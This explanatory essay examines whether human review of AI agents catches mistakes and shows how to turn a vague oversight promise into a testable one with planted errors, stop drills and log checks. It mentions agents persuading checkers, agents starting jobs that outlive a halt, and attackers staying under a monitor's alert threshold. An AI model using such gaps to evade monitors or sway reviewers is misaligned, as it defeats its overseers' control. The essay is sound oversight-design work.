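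On average, combinations of people and AI beat people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, a medium to large improvement, but did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. When people outperformed the AI, the combination did 0.46 standard deviations better than people alone, but when the AI outperformed people, it did 0.54 worse than the AI alone.

In one of the experiments, people scored 55% at spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI 73% and the combination 69%. People scored 81% at identifying birds, the AI 73% and the combination 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to overrule the AI.

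The pattern has persisted with generative AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, covered 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. Human-AI combinations did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone but 0.35 worse than the better of the person or the AI alone. The second figure is based on only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because few experiments tested the AI alone. AI agents selected the papers and extracted the data, with only small checks by the researchers.

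These averages give reason not to assume that a human reviewer adds safety, especially as AI improves. They don't justify removing the reviewer from every task, because average performance doesn't account for the severity of mistakes. A reviewer who wrongly overrules ten minor decisions but stops one fatal drug dose may be worth keeping. In the 2026 analysis, results were better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, although this may reflect other differences between the experiments.

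### Skill after routine AI use

The best-known recent evidence of skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for precancerous growths called adenomas. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI to help detect them. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without AI in the three months after, more than 1,400 in total.

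The share of these procedures in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, according to HMP Global Learning Network. The confidence interval for the six-point drop is 1.6 to 10.5 points. According to Fortune (2025), Romańczyk suggested that over-reliance on AI was partly responsible.

The study was observational, so something else may have changed at the same time, such as the doctors' workload. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, urged caution for this reason in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025). *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a commentary on another colonoscopy study, by Okumura and colleagues, calls that study's results reassuring. So it is still uncertain whether AI generally erodes doctors' skill. An organisation that relies on people to take over from AI should regularly test them without it.

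### Approval in 1.2 seconds

In 2023 ProPublica reported on a system that the American health insurer Cigna used to reject claims. Software checked whether each claimed test or treatment was on Cigna's list of those accepted for the patient's diagnosis. If it was not, the claim went to a company doctor for denial. Over two months in 2022, doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

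Former employees said Cigna's doctors signed denials in batches without opening patient files, and one said 50 took about ten seconds. Many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds, so the signature may have made the process look compliant even though the software had in effect decided. Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. It said it had built the system to speed up payment for routine screenings. The Hospitalist reports that two Cigna plan members later sued over the system.

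One patient, Nick van Terheyden, appealed after Cigna refused to pay for a $350 blood test. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial. Seven months after the test, an independent doctor read his medical record and found the test justified, and Cigna paid. Cigna had estimated that only 5% of people would appeal such denials, so a low number of successful appeals would have been poor evidence that the denials were sound.

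### Why a high approval rate proves nothing alone

Anthropic reported in an article that users accept 93% of Claude Code's requests for permission to act, and warned of "approval fatigue". Later, in August 2026, it put the figure at 97%.

Either figure could describe careful or careless users. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 30 are dangerous. A careful reviewer who rejects exactly those 30 and a careless one who rejects 30 at random both approve 97% of requests, but the careless one stops only about one dangerous request on average. The rate also depends on which requests reach a person. If a company lets routine commands through automatically, its reviewers will see a riskier mix and may reject a larger share without being more careful.

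Anthropic found stronger evidence of careless approval when it planted dangerous commands in a test. The paid testers stopped about 17% of these commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests, which is consistent with fading vigilance. The testers were not protecting their own code and approval had no real consequences, so developers at work may be more careful.

Even so, the testers would have added little to the software that Anthropic tried on the same commands. They caught only six commands that the software missed, so using both would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

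People seem to review some kinds of request more carefully than others. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval. A plan gives them a meaningful choice before work begins, while a command may be one of many technical details they see that day. But many of the rejections may have been about style or preference, so they do not show that users would spot a dangerous plan.

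### Ben Green's objection to oversight rules

Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, argued in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that oversight rules can do harm. He examined 41 policies and found that they generally relied on people to do things that research suggested they do poorly, such as recognising when an algorithm is wrong. Such a rule can make a flawed system seem acceptable, because officials can answer any objection by pointing to the person who makes the final decision. If the system causes harm, that person can take the blame for a tool that others chose and designed.

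Similarly, after the F-18 shootdown, the Army's board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for failing to abort the missile in flight. Hawley thought this was unwarranted because the crew had followed its training and the board was judging with hindsight. A reprimand also doesn't correct a system that reports false missiles.

Defenders of human oversight can reply that it works in some tasks when the people are capable and the process suits them, as in the bird experiment. It also worked in Van Terheyden's appeal, where the independent doctor read the record, had no stake in the denial and could overturn it. Without any human review, Van Terheyden would probably have had to pay the bill.

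This reply shows that human oversight is sometimes useful, which Green does not deny. He wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and to produce evidence that their proposed oversight works before they rely on it. The burden of proof belongs with the organisation that runs the system, because it can test its reviewers and the people affected by its decisions usually can't.

### Signs of real judgment

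An assessor can look for five signs that reviewers exercise judgment: enough time per case, disagreement when warranted, independent information, authority to refuse and no penalty for stopping.

The time reviewers spend on each case is the easiest thing to check. If reading the evidence takes two minutes and the typical approval takes two seconds, the reviewer is not reading it. Averages can hide this, because a few long reviews can offset hundreds of instant ones, so the assessor should ask for the full distribution of times. A long review doesn't prove that the reviewer thought about the case, since they may have left it open while doing something else. And an expert may need only a moment to reject an obviously destructive command.

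Disagreement is useful evidence only if the reviewer is right to disagree. The professionals in the European Commission experiment often rejected the AI's advice but still did not prevent discrimination. If a company set a target of rejecting 5% of requests, reviewers might meet it by rejecting requests at random. The assessor should have an independent expert examine a sample of both approvals and refusals, because looking only at refusals would miss the harmful actions that reviewers approved.

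Independent information lets a reviewer check a system's output against another source. For a coding agent, the reviewer might see the actual command and the list of files it will delete, as well as the agent's explanation. Anthropic withholds the agent's own messages from the software that checks Claude Code's actions so that the agent cannot persuade it to approve something dangerous, and human reviewers can be persuaded too. But two screens fed by the same faulty sensor are not independent, and separate sources can still agree on a wrong answer, as they did before Ramos's platoon fired on its own men in Afghanistan. Access logs can show whether reviewers opened the extra evidence, but not whether they understood it.

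A reviewer has authority to refuse if the action stops when they say no. A job description may grant this authority even if the software lets the action proceed after a timeout or a manager routinely reverses refusals. The assessor should ask for recent refusals and trace what happened after each one. If there are none, the system may have made no serious mistakes, so the assessor would learn more from a trial refusal.

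Penalties for stopping are often informal. Cigna sent its doctors monthly scorecards showing how many cases they had cleared. According to a 2024 ProPublica report reposted by PNHP, a doctors' campaign group, the company's dashboards in early 2022 listed four minutes for deciding whether to approve a treatment in advance. Debby Day, a doctor who worked there, recalled colleagues saying they could not do the cases well in that time. She told ProPublica that her bosses cared more about speed than about being right, and Cigna threatened to fire her. A written promise not to punish refusals would mean little if bonuses still depended on speed. Reviewers who are blamed only for harmful approvals, on the other hand, may refuse everything doubtful. The assessor should ask how managers treat both needless stops and missed errors.

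A reviewer could show all five signs and still miss most serious mistakes. To find out how many a reviewer catches, someone has to plant known errors among the cases and count.

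## Rewriting an oversight promise so that it can be tested

"Humans maintain appropriate oversight of our AI agents" is a typical oversight promise, and no test result could contradict it. If a reviewer approves a disastrous command, the company can reply that a light check was appropriate for routine work. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) warn in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* that without concrete standards "virtually any implementation could be considered compliant".

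Langer and colleagues describe two ways to check oversight. In the first, an auditor uses a checklist to confirm, for example, that a stop button exists and that reviewers have been warned about automation bias. In the second, an empirical test, reviewers monitor the system while someone measures how many faulty outputs they catch. Checklists take little effort, but a company can pass one with oversight that doesn't work. Tests need people who can design experiments, and a result from one workplace may not apply to another. Langer and colleagues suggest adding a test where a checklist gives no clear answer. A test will usually be necessary for an AI agent's reviewers, because no document can show whether they notice mistakes.

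### Eight questions to answer in order

To turn a vague promise into a testable one, its author can answer these questions:

1. Which actions does the promise cover?
2. Which role is responsible for checking them?
3. What information does that person get?
4. How much time do they have?
5. What can they stop, and how?
6. What does the system do if nobody answers?
7. What does the company measure, and what result is a pass?
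8. Who sees the result?

The loop terms can't replace these answers, because writers can mean different things by them. A guide from Spain's AI agency, AESIA (2025), uses "human on the loop" for people who review actions afterwards and can reverse them, whereas most writers use it for someone who watches the system live.

Research on what makes an overseer effective helps with the second to fifth questions. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue that an overseer needs causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions.

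Causal power is the ability to change what the system does or its effects. Sterz and colleagues warn against "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that doesn't work or a workplace that ignores the overseer's decisions by default. Lack of power may also affect how overseers see their role. In an experiment in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and less causally linked to a drone crash, than those who had one.

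Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation to recognise a risk and choose a response. It depends on time as well as information, since a reviewer with five seconds can't use a ten-page explanation. A system's recommendation can also anchor a reviewer's judgment, so it may help to let reviewers form their own view before seeing it.

Self-control includes the ability to keep paying attention. Sterz and colleagues give the example of someone overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles, a job so dull that a normal person's mind would wander. To address this, a promise can limit how long anyone reviews without a break.

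An overseer has fitting intentions if they want to reduce the risk and have no strong reason to do otherwise. An engineer who is waiting for an agent to finish a task should not review its requests. If reviewers have to write a report for every refusal but not for an approval, some will approve doubtful requests to avoid the paperwork.

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018), a philosophical account, adds two requirements, "tracking" and "tracing". Tracking requires a system to respond to the moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it. Suppose a company lets an agent delete old records, and then a court orders the company to keep them. An agent that continues deleting because nobody updated its settings fails the tracking condition, even if an engineer approved the task last month. The promise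 therefore needs to include an expiry date for approvals or a rule for reopening them.

Under the tracing condition, every outcome must be traceable to at least one person involved in the system's design or operation. Logs and a duty roster can provide a name, but Sterz and colleagues would hold the named person morally responsible only if that person had causal power, epistemic access and self-control. Without evidence of all three, the named person may be only a scapegoat.

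### A driving rule with a handover time

International car regulations already give numerical answers to most of the eight questions. The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers systems that keep a car in its lane at up to 130 km/h. These systems may operate only on roads where pedestrians and cyclists are prohibited and opposing traffic is physically separated. The car drives itself, but the driver must be available to take over.

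When the system can't handle a situation, such as missing lane markings, it prompts the driver to take control. The prompt combines a visual signal with a sound or vibration and must escalate within four seconds. The car keeps driving in the meantime, and if the driver doesn't respond, it begins an automatic stop no earlier than ten seconds after the prompt. After a severe failure, the stop may begin immediately. If a collision is imminent, the car can brake or swerve without waiting for the driver.

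A car at 130 km/h covers about 360 metres in ten seconds. During the automatic stop, the system is meant to brake no harder than 4 metres per second squared, which takes at least another 160 metres from that speed. For an event known in advance, such as the end of the permitted road, the system must request a takeover early enough for the car to stop in time even if the driver does nothing. The regulation in effect requires intervention time to be shorter than the time to harm.

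The regulation also requires the system to check that the driver is available. If at least two signs, such as blinking and deliberate head movement, haven't confirmed this within the past 30 seconds, the system must treat the driver as unavailable. It then gives a warning, and asks the driver to take over if the warning has lasted 15 seconds. A company could similarly check that its engineer is at the desk before an agent starts a risky job.

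The rule gives the driver at least ten seconds before the stop begins, but a distracted person may not be able to understand the traffic in that time. The rule's main strength is that the car stops even if the driver has fainted. Software agents often lack such a simple safe state, so their developers have to create one, for example by making the agent finish the current record and then halt.

Fully driverless vehicles have no driver who can take over. The rules that a UN forum adopted for them in June rely on a safety case from the manufacturer, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). A company whose agents act too fast for anyone to intervene should likewise promise tested limits instead of claiming that a person supervises each action.

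DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the German edition of a draft European standard, includes oversight clauses on reaction time, overloaded overseers, testing for automation bias and moving a system to a safe state. Another clause covers cases where real-time human intervention is technically infeasible, so the drafters evidently expect some systems to be too fast for it. DIN's public enquiry closed on 7 October, and the text may still change. Until it is final, companies have to choose and defend their own figures.

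### The promise with numbers

Take the company from the earlier example, whose backups become useless 15 minutes after an agent starts deleting customer records by mistake. Suppose its agents also send engineers about 200 requests a day for approval. The Pentagon directive, which itself calls for testable requirements, supplies a pattern for the rewrite: set limits on time and area, and make the system stop or obtain human input when it reaches them. The company's promise could then read as follows, with illustrative figures:

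1. An agent may work only on the billing system, for at most four hours per task, and may change at most 500 records. When it reaches a limit it stops, and it continues only if the duty engineer approves an extension.
2. Within those limits, an agent cannot delete customer records, change access rights or send data outside the company until the duty engineer approves the action. The same rule covers any series of smaller steps with the same effect.
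3. A trained duty engineer is at work whenever an agent is running. The duty engineer did not assign the agent's task and reviews requests for no more than two hours without a break.
4. The duty engineer sees the exact command, the records or people it affects, and the result of a trial run on copied data. The agent's own explanation appears only after these.
5. The duty engineer can shut any agent out of the live system with one command and needs nobody's permission. Managers do not penalise mistaken stops.
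6. A request lapses after 30 minutes without approval, and the action does not happen. After an alert, the system shuts the agent out within five minutes unless the duty engineer has established that the alert is false. Mistaken deletions stop within ten minutes of the first one.
7. Each quarter, tests must show with 95% confidence that duty engineers refuse at least 95% of dangerous requests and at most 5% of harmless ones. Every stop drill must meet the ten-minute limit. After a failure, agents cannot request the actions in paragraph 2 until the company passes a new test.
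8. The company publishes the results, including failures, within 30 days of the end of each quarter. An outside assessor gets the full records.

To enforce paragraph 1, the company has to give the agent an account with no access to other systems and count its changes with software that the agent can't alter.

Under paragraph 6, the ten-minute limit no longer depends on a fast human response. If the monitor takes three minutes to detect the deletions, the engineer has five to investigate, and the shutdown takes one, the agent stops after nine minutes. The new rule would have saved the records the company lost in the earlier Sunday night example. It would also interrupt useful work after every false alarm that the engineer couldn't resolve in five minutes.

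Letting an unanswered request lapse is sensible for deletions, because waiting until morning rarely does harm. An agent that assigns ambulances would need a different default, since inaction could kill someone.

Staffing has to match the promise too. If each review takes two minutes, 200 requests a day take nearly seven hours. One engineer on duty at a time can handle that if agents run around the clock, but not if most of the requests arrive between nine and ten in the morning.

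Some words still need definitions. The company could call a request "dangerous" if two engineers outside the review team, with plenty of time and full access to the data, agree that the duty engineer should refuse it. It has to settle such definitions before the test, because otherwise a manager could decide afterwards that the missed requests were not dangerous.

### How many errors to plant

In a seeded-error test, someone outside the review team writes requests that the duty engineer should refuse and puts them in the queue. If the engineer approves one, the test software intercepts the command before it takes effect.

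AESIA recommends a similar "forced error" mode. In its example, an AI system proposes an unsuitable insulin dose based on abnormal blood readings, and the doctor must notice the problem and enter the right dose. The agency would allow this mode only in test environments, because a planted error in live use might harm a patient. That restriction makes sense for insulin, but people who know they are being tested are probably more careful than usual, so the result may overstate their everyday performance. A software company can run the test in its live queue if it can guarantee that test commands have no effect even when approved. Otherwise it should follow AESIA's restriction and treat the result as optimistic.

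The number of planted errors determines how much a good result proves. Suppose the engineers catch 59 out of 59. If their true detection rate were 95%, they would have only a 4.8% chance of a perfect score, because 0.95 multiplied by itself 59 times is 0.048. With a lower detection rate, the chance would be smaller still. A perfect score therefore supports a rate of at least 95%, with 95% confidence. To support 99%, the engineers would have to catch 299 out of 299, since 0.99 multiplied by itself 299 times is just under 0.05. The general formula for a test with no misses is:

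number of planted errors = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(detection rate), rounded up

Tests can also allow some misses if they are larger. Each row assumes that the company fixed the number of errors beforehand.

| Planted errors | Missed | Detection rate supported with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | At least 86% |
| 59 | 0 | At least 95% |
| 59 | 1 | At least 92% |
| 59 | 3 | At least 87% |
| 93 | 1 | At least 95% |
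| 181 | 4 | At least 95% |
| 299 | 0 | At least 99% |

The calculation assumes that the planted errors are a fair sample of the dangerous requests engineers might face, and that one catch doesn't make the next more likely. Fifty-nine copies of the same mistake would break the second assumption, because an engineer who recognised the first would recognise the rest.

The result also describes the team as a whole. If ten engineers share 59 planted errors, each sees about six. Someone who catches only 80% of errors would still catch all six about a quarter of the time, so a team's pass doesn't show that every member is reliable.

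Whether 95% is enough depends on how often agents make dangerous requests. With ten such requests a quarter, a 95% detection rate leaves a 40% chance that at least one gets through, and a 99% rate leaves about a 10% chance. But testing for 99% might keep engineers unusually alert, because it takes 299 planted errors rather than 59. In a quarter with about 18,000 requests, that is one request in 60 rather than one in 300. Spread over a year, the 299 errors are one request in 240, so the company could test for 95% every quarter and for 99% once a year.

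### What a failed test means

Suppose the engineers catch 56 of the 59 planted errors. The company has failed its own test, because this result only supports the claim that the detection rate is at least 87%, not the promised 95%. The company might still round the observed rate of 94.9% to 95% in a press release.

A team that catches exactly 95% of errors would miss at least three of 59 more than half the time, so the failure doesn't prove that the true catch rate is below 95%. But the company promised to show that its oversight works, and it hasn't done so.

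The individual misses are more useful than the total. Suppose all three were among the 15 planted requests to change access rights. Then the engineers caught every dangerous deletion and data transfer but missed one in five dangerous access changes. On inspection, their screen turns out to show the name of the group receiving access but not its members, and one group includes outside contractors.

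Under paragraph 7 of the promise, agents can no longer request deletions, access changes or data transfers, and staff must do this work themselves. The company adds the members' names to the screen and runs a new test. The test needs new errors because the engineers may remember the old ones. It should also include more faulty access changes, because even catching 15 out of 15 would support a catch rate of only 82% for that kind of request.

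The company must not keep adding trials until it passes. For example, a test of 59 trials might allow no misses, while a test of 93 allows one. If the team missed one of 59, the company might plant another 34 to reach 93. A team whose true catch rate is 95% should pass by luck no more than 5% of the time, but with this second chance it would pass 7.5% of the time.

Managers may reasonably find the 59-error test unfair. A team that catches 98% of dangerous requests has only a 30% chance of catching all 59 errors, so it would fail most quarters. A test with 181 errors and up to four misses allowed applies the same 95% standard but gives that team a 70% chance of passing. However, the company has to write three times as many realistic errors.

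### False alarms

An engineer who refused every request would pass any detection test but stop the company's work. The promise therefore needs a limit on needless refusals. At 200 requests a day, a 5% rate means about ten needless refusals. If each takes up 15 minutes of a colleague's time, the company loses two and a half hours of work a day.

A second engineer can measure this rate by re-examining a random sample of ordinary requests without seeing the duty engineers' decisions. By the same arithmetic, if the sample contains 181 harmless requests and the duty engineers refused no more than four of them, the result supports a needless-refusal rate of at most 5%.

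The two rates have to appear together. Suppose detection rises from 90% to 97% after a training course, while needless refusals rise from 3% to 30%. The engineers may have become more cautious without getting better at telling dangerous requests from harmless ones. That might be a good trade in an emergency service, but here it would mean 60 needless refusals a day, and frustrated managers would soon press the engineers to approve more.

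The automatic shutdown needs the same scrutiny. The company should count how often it stops an agent that was doing nothing wrong.

### Why test items must resemble real ones

A planted request to "delete all customers" tests very little, since almost anyone would refuse it. A better test is a request to delete 214 supposedly duplicate records, nine of which are not duplicates. The trial run lists all 214, so an engineer who checks the list properly has a chance of finding the nine. In Anthropic's test of Claude Code, paid testers stopped few of the commands even though they were clearly dangerous, so a company should not assume that its engineers would catch subtle ones.

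Good material for planted requests comes from past incidents, near misses and mistakes the company's own agents made during development. An agent can also generate plausible errors, which is useful because its real mistakes may come with confident, well-written explanations. The planted requests should arrive at ordinary times, including the end of long shifts, and in the same format as real ones. If every real request has a ticket number and the planted ones don't, engineers will learn to spot the missing number.

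After the test, the company can check for such clues by asking engineers to guess which errors in a mixed set are planted and which are real. If they do much better than chance, the planted errors are recognisable, and the detection rate probably overstates performance on real ones.

Even realistic test items cover only failures that somebody has thought of. A new model may make mistakes that no earlier agent made, and engineers who scored 59 out of 59 on the old kinds of mistake may miss them. The company should repeat the test whenever it changes the model or gives agents new tools, rather than wait for the end of the quarter. Langer and colleagues list how often to retest as an unsolved problem, because companies may update systems and replace staff often.

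### Stop drills and log checks

A stop drill tests whether the company can halt an agent in time. The tester sets up fictional customers in the live system and has an agent start deleting them. The clock starts at the first deletion, so the time includes the monitor's delay, and stops when the last command has taken effect. The engineers know that drills happen but not when.

The tester then checks whether the agent and everything it started have stopped. The agent may have started other agents or scheduled a job for midnight, and these could keep running after it halts. The tester also checks that the system is in a safe state, with no half-deleted records.

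In some drills, the tester should ask the duty engineer not to respond, to find out whether the automatic shutdown works. In the others, the company should record the engineer's response time separately from the shutdown time. Otherwise the company might not notice that nobody answers alerts on Sundays, because the automatic shutdown would still work.

Drills take more effort than planted requests, so the company will run fewer of them. At five a month, it will run 15 a quarter, and if all 15 succeed, it can claim only that the success rate is at least 82%. After a year with 60 successes in 60 drills, it can claim at least 95%. A single failure would still break the promise in paragraph 7 that every drill will meet the limit.

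Log checks cover rules that software should enforce without exception, and they let the company examine every case. Suppose the database recorded 6,140 deletions by agents in a quarter, but the approval log recorded only 6,137 approvals. At least three deletions went ahead without approval, and the assessor needs to find out how. This check works only if the two logs come from separate systems and the agents can't edit either.

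An assessor can use the same records to check whether approvals came before the actions, whether lapsed requests really lapsed, whether the approver was on duty, and how long each review took. Forty approvals in one minute are enough to show that something is wrong, even without a seeded-error test. A separate part of the planned European standard, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), covers logging.

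### Who could run the tests

A company that writes, runs and marks its own test has many chances to make the test easy. Three recent arrangements could bring in outsiders, but they differ in the access outsiders would get and the limits on what they may publish.

Six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, have had employee-like access at Anthropic since October. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the aim is to close the gap between what evaluators understand about the company's systems and what the company knows. METR's staff have company laptops, office space and access to internal tools, according to Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*. Anthropic cannot veto publication, but it can require redactions in narrow categories agreed beforehand, such as customer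 data and model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

METR's first reports after that announcement show how much redactions can matter. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, a broader right than the October categories gave. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose that they depended on redacted material.

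METR could also disagree with the company. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but thought the models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold already. This disagreement is good evidence of independence, though readers have to take much of the reasoning on trust.

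Both reports are about AI that speeds up AI research, and testing whether Anthropic's staff catch dangerous requests would be a separate task. People with METR's access would be well placed to do this by planting errors in internal queues and comparing logs, but they would need Anthropic's agreement to interfere with live work.

In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire to work as embedded assessors. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request publication delays. The scope is the first thing to check, since an assessor hired to study a model's behaviour may have no right to time a stop drill. Delays would also matter, because a test result published six months late may describe a model and a review team that no longer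 exist.

Illinois will require large frontier developers to have annual independent audits from 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), describes this as the first such state law. Unlike a voluntary agreement, which developers could decline to renew, these audits are mandatory. But an annual audit may miss a team whose oversight deteriorates in the spring and recovers by the autumn, and a promise of "appropriate oversight" gives the auditor little to test. How far anyone can rely on an audit depends on which records the auditor could open, whether the auditor ran any tests, and how much of the report is public.

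These arrangements cover a few large developers. A business that only uses agents has to find its own tester, such as an internal audit team that doesn't report to the head of engineering. A major customer could also negotiate the right to plant errors. That would be a cheap and fairly strong check, because the business couldn't know in advance what the customer would send.

### Objections to precise promises

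Critics of targets argue that people will work towards the number and neglect its purpose. The company in the example could write errors that are easy to catch, put its best engineers on duty when it expects a test, or reclassify risky actions so that they no longer need approval. Having outsiders write the errors, keeping test dates unannounced and publishing the list of covered actions make these tricks harder but not impossible, so the assessor should also watch for a detection rate that stays high while real incidents increase. A vague promise is no safer, because a company can keep it without changing anything.

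The fear that precision removes flexibility is a weak argument against putting numbers in one company's promise about one group of agents, because the company already knows the task, the staff and how long its backups last. Sterz and colleagues make the argument about their own definition of effective oversight, calling its vagueness "an essential feature" because different situations need different amounts of knowledge and power. The US government defends the word "appropriate" in much the same way.

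A precise promise can also leave room for judgment. If the 500-record limit interrupts an urgent repair, the duty engineer can approve an extension. The company can also change the limit, provided it dates each version, gives its reasons and repeats the tests, but it cannot wait until after an accident to decide what the promise meant.

Small firms face a more serious difficulty because they handle too few requests to hide many planted errors. A business whose agents make five requests a day handles about 450 in a quarter, so 59 planted errors would be about one request in eight, and engineers would come to expect them. Such a firm could plant 20 errors over a year and claim a detection rate of 86%, or limit its agents so tightly that it needs fewer approvals. Either would be more honest than claiming 95% without a test. Langer and colleagues point out that vague standards also burden small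 businesses, which may not have a compliance department to work out what the law requires.

The security objection to publishing results is that they help attackers, which is true of some details. If a monitor raises an alert at 20 deletions a minute, an attacker who knows this will delete 19. The company should therefore keep alert thresholds, planted errors and drill dates confidential. It can publish the detection rate, the rate of needless refusals, the number of trials and the slowest stop without helping attackers much. A report that engineers missed dangerous access changes is more sensitive, but under paragraph 7 agents will already have lost the ability to request such changes when it appears.

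Confidentiality limits what readers can learn, as the redactions in METR's assessment show. If a company withholds part of a test result, its outside assessor should be free to say what kind of information is missing and whether the conclusion depends on it.
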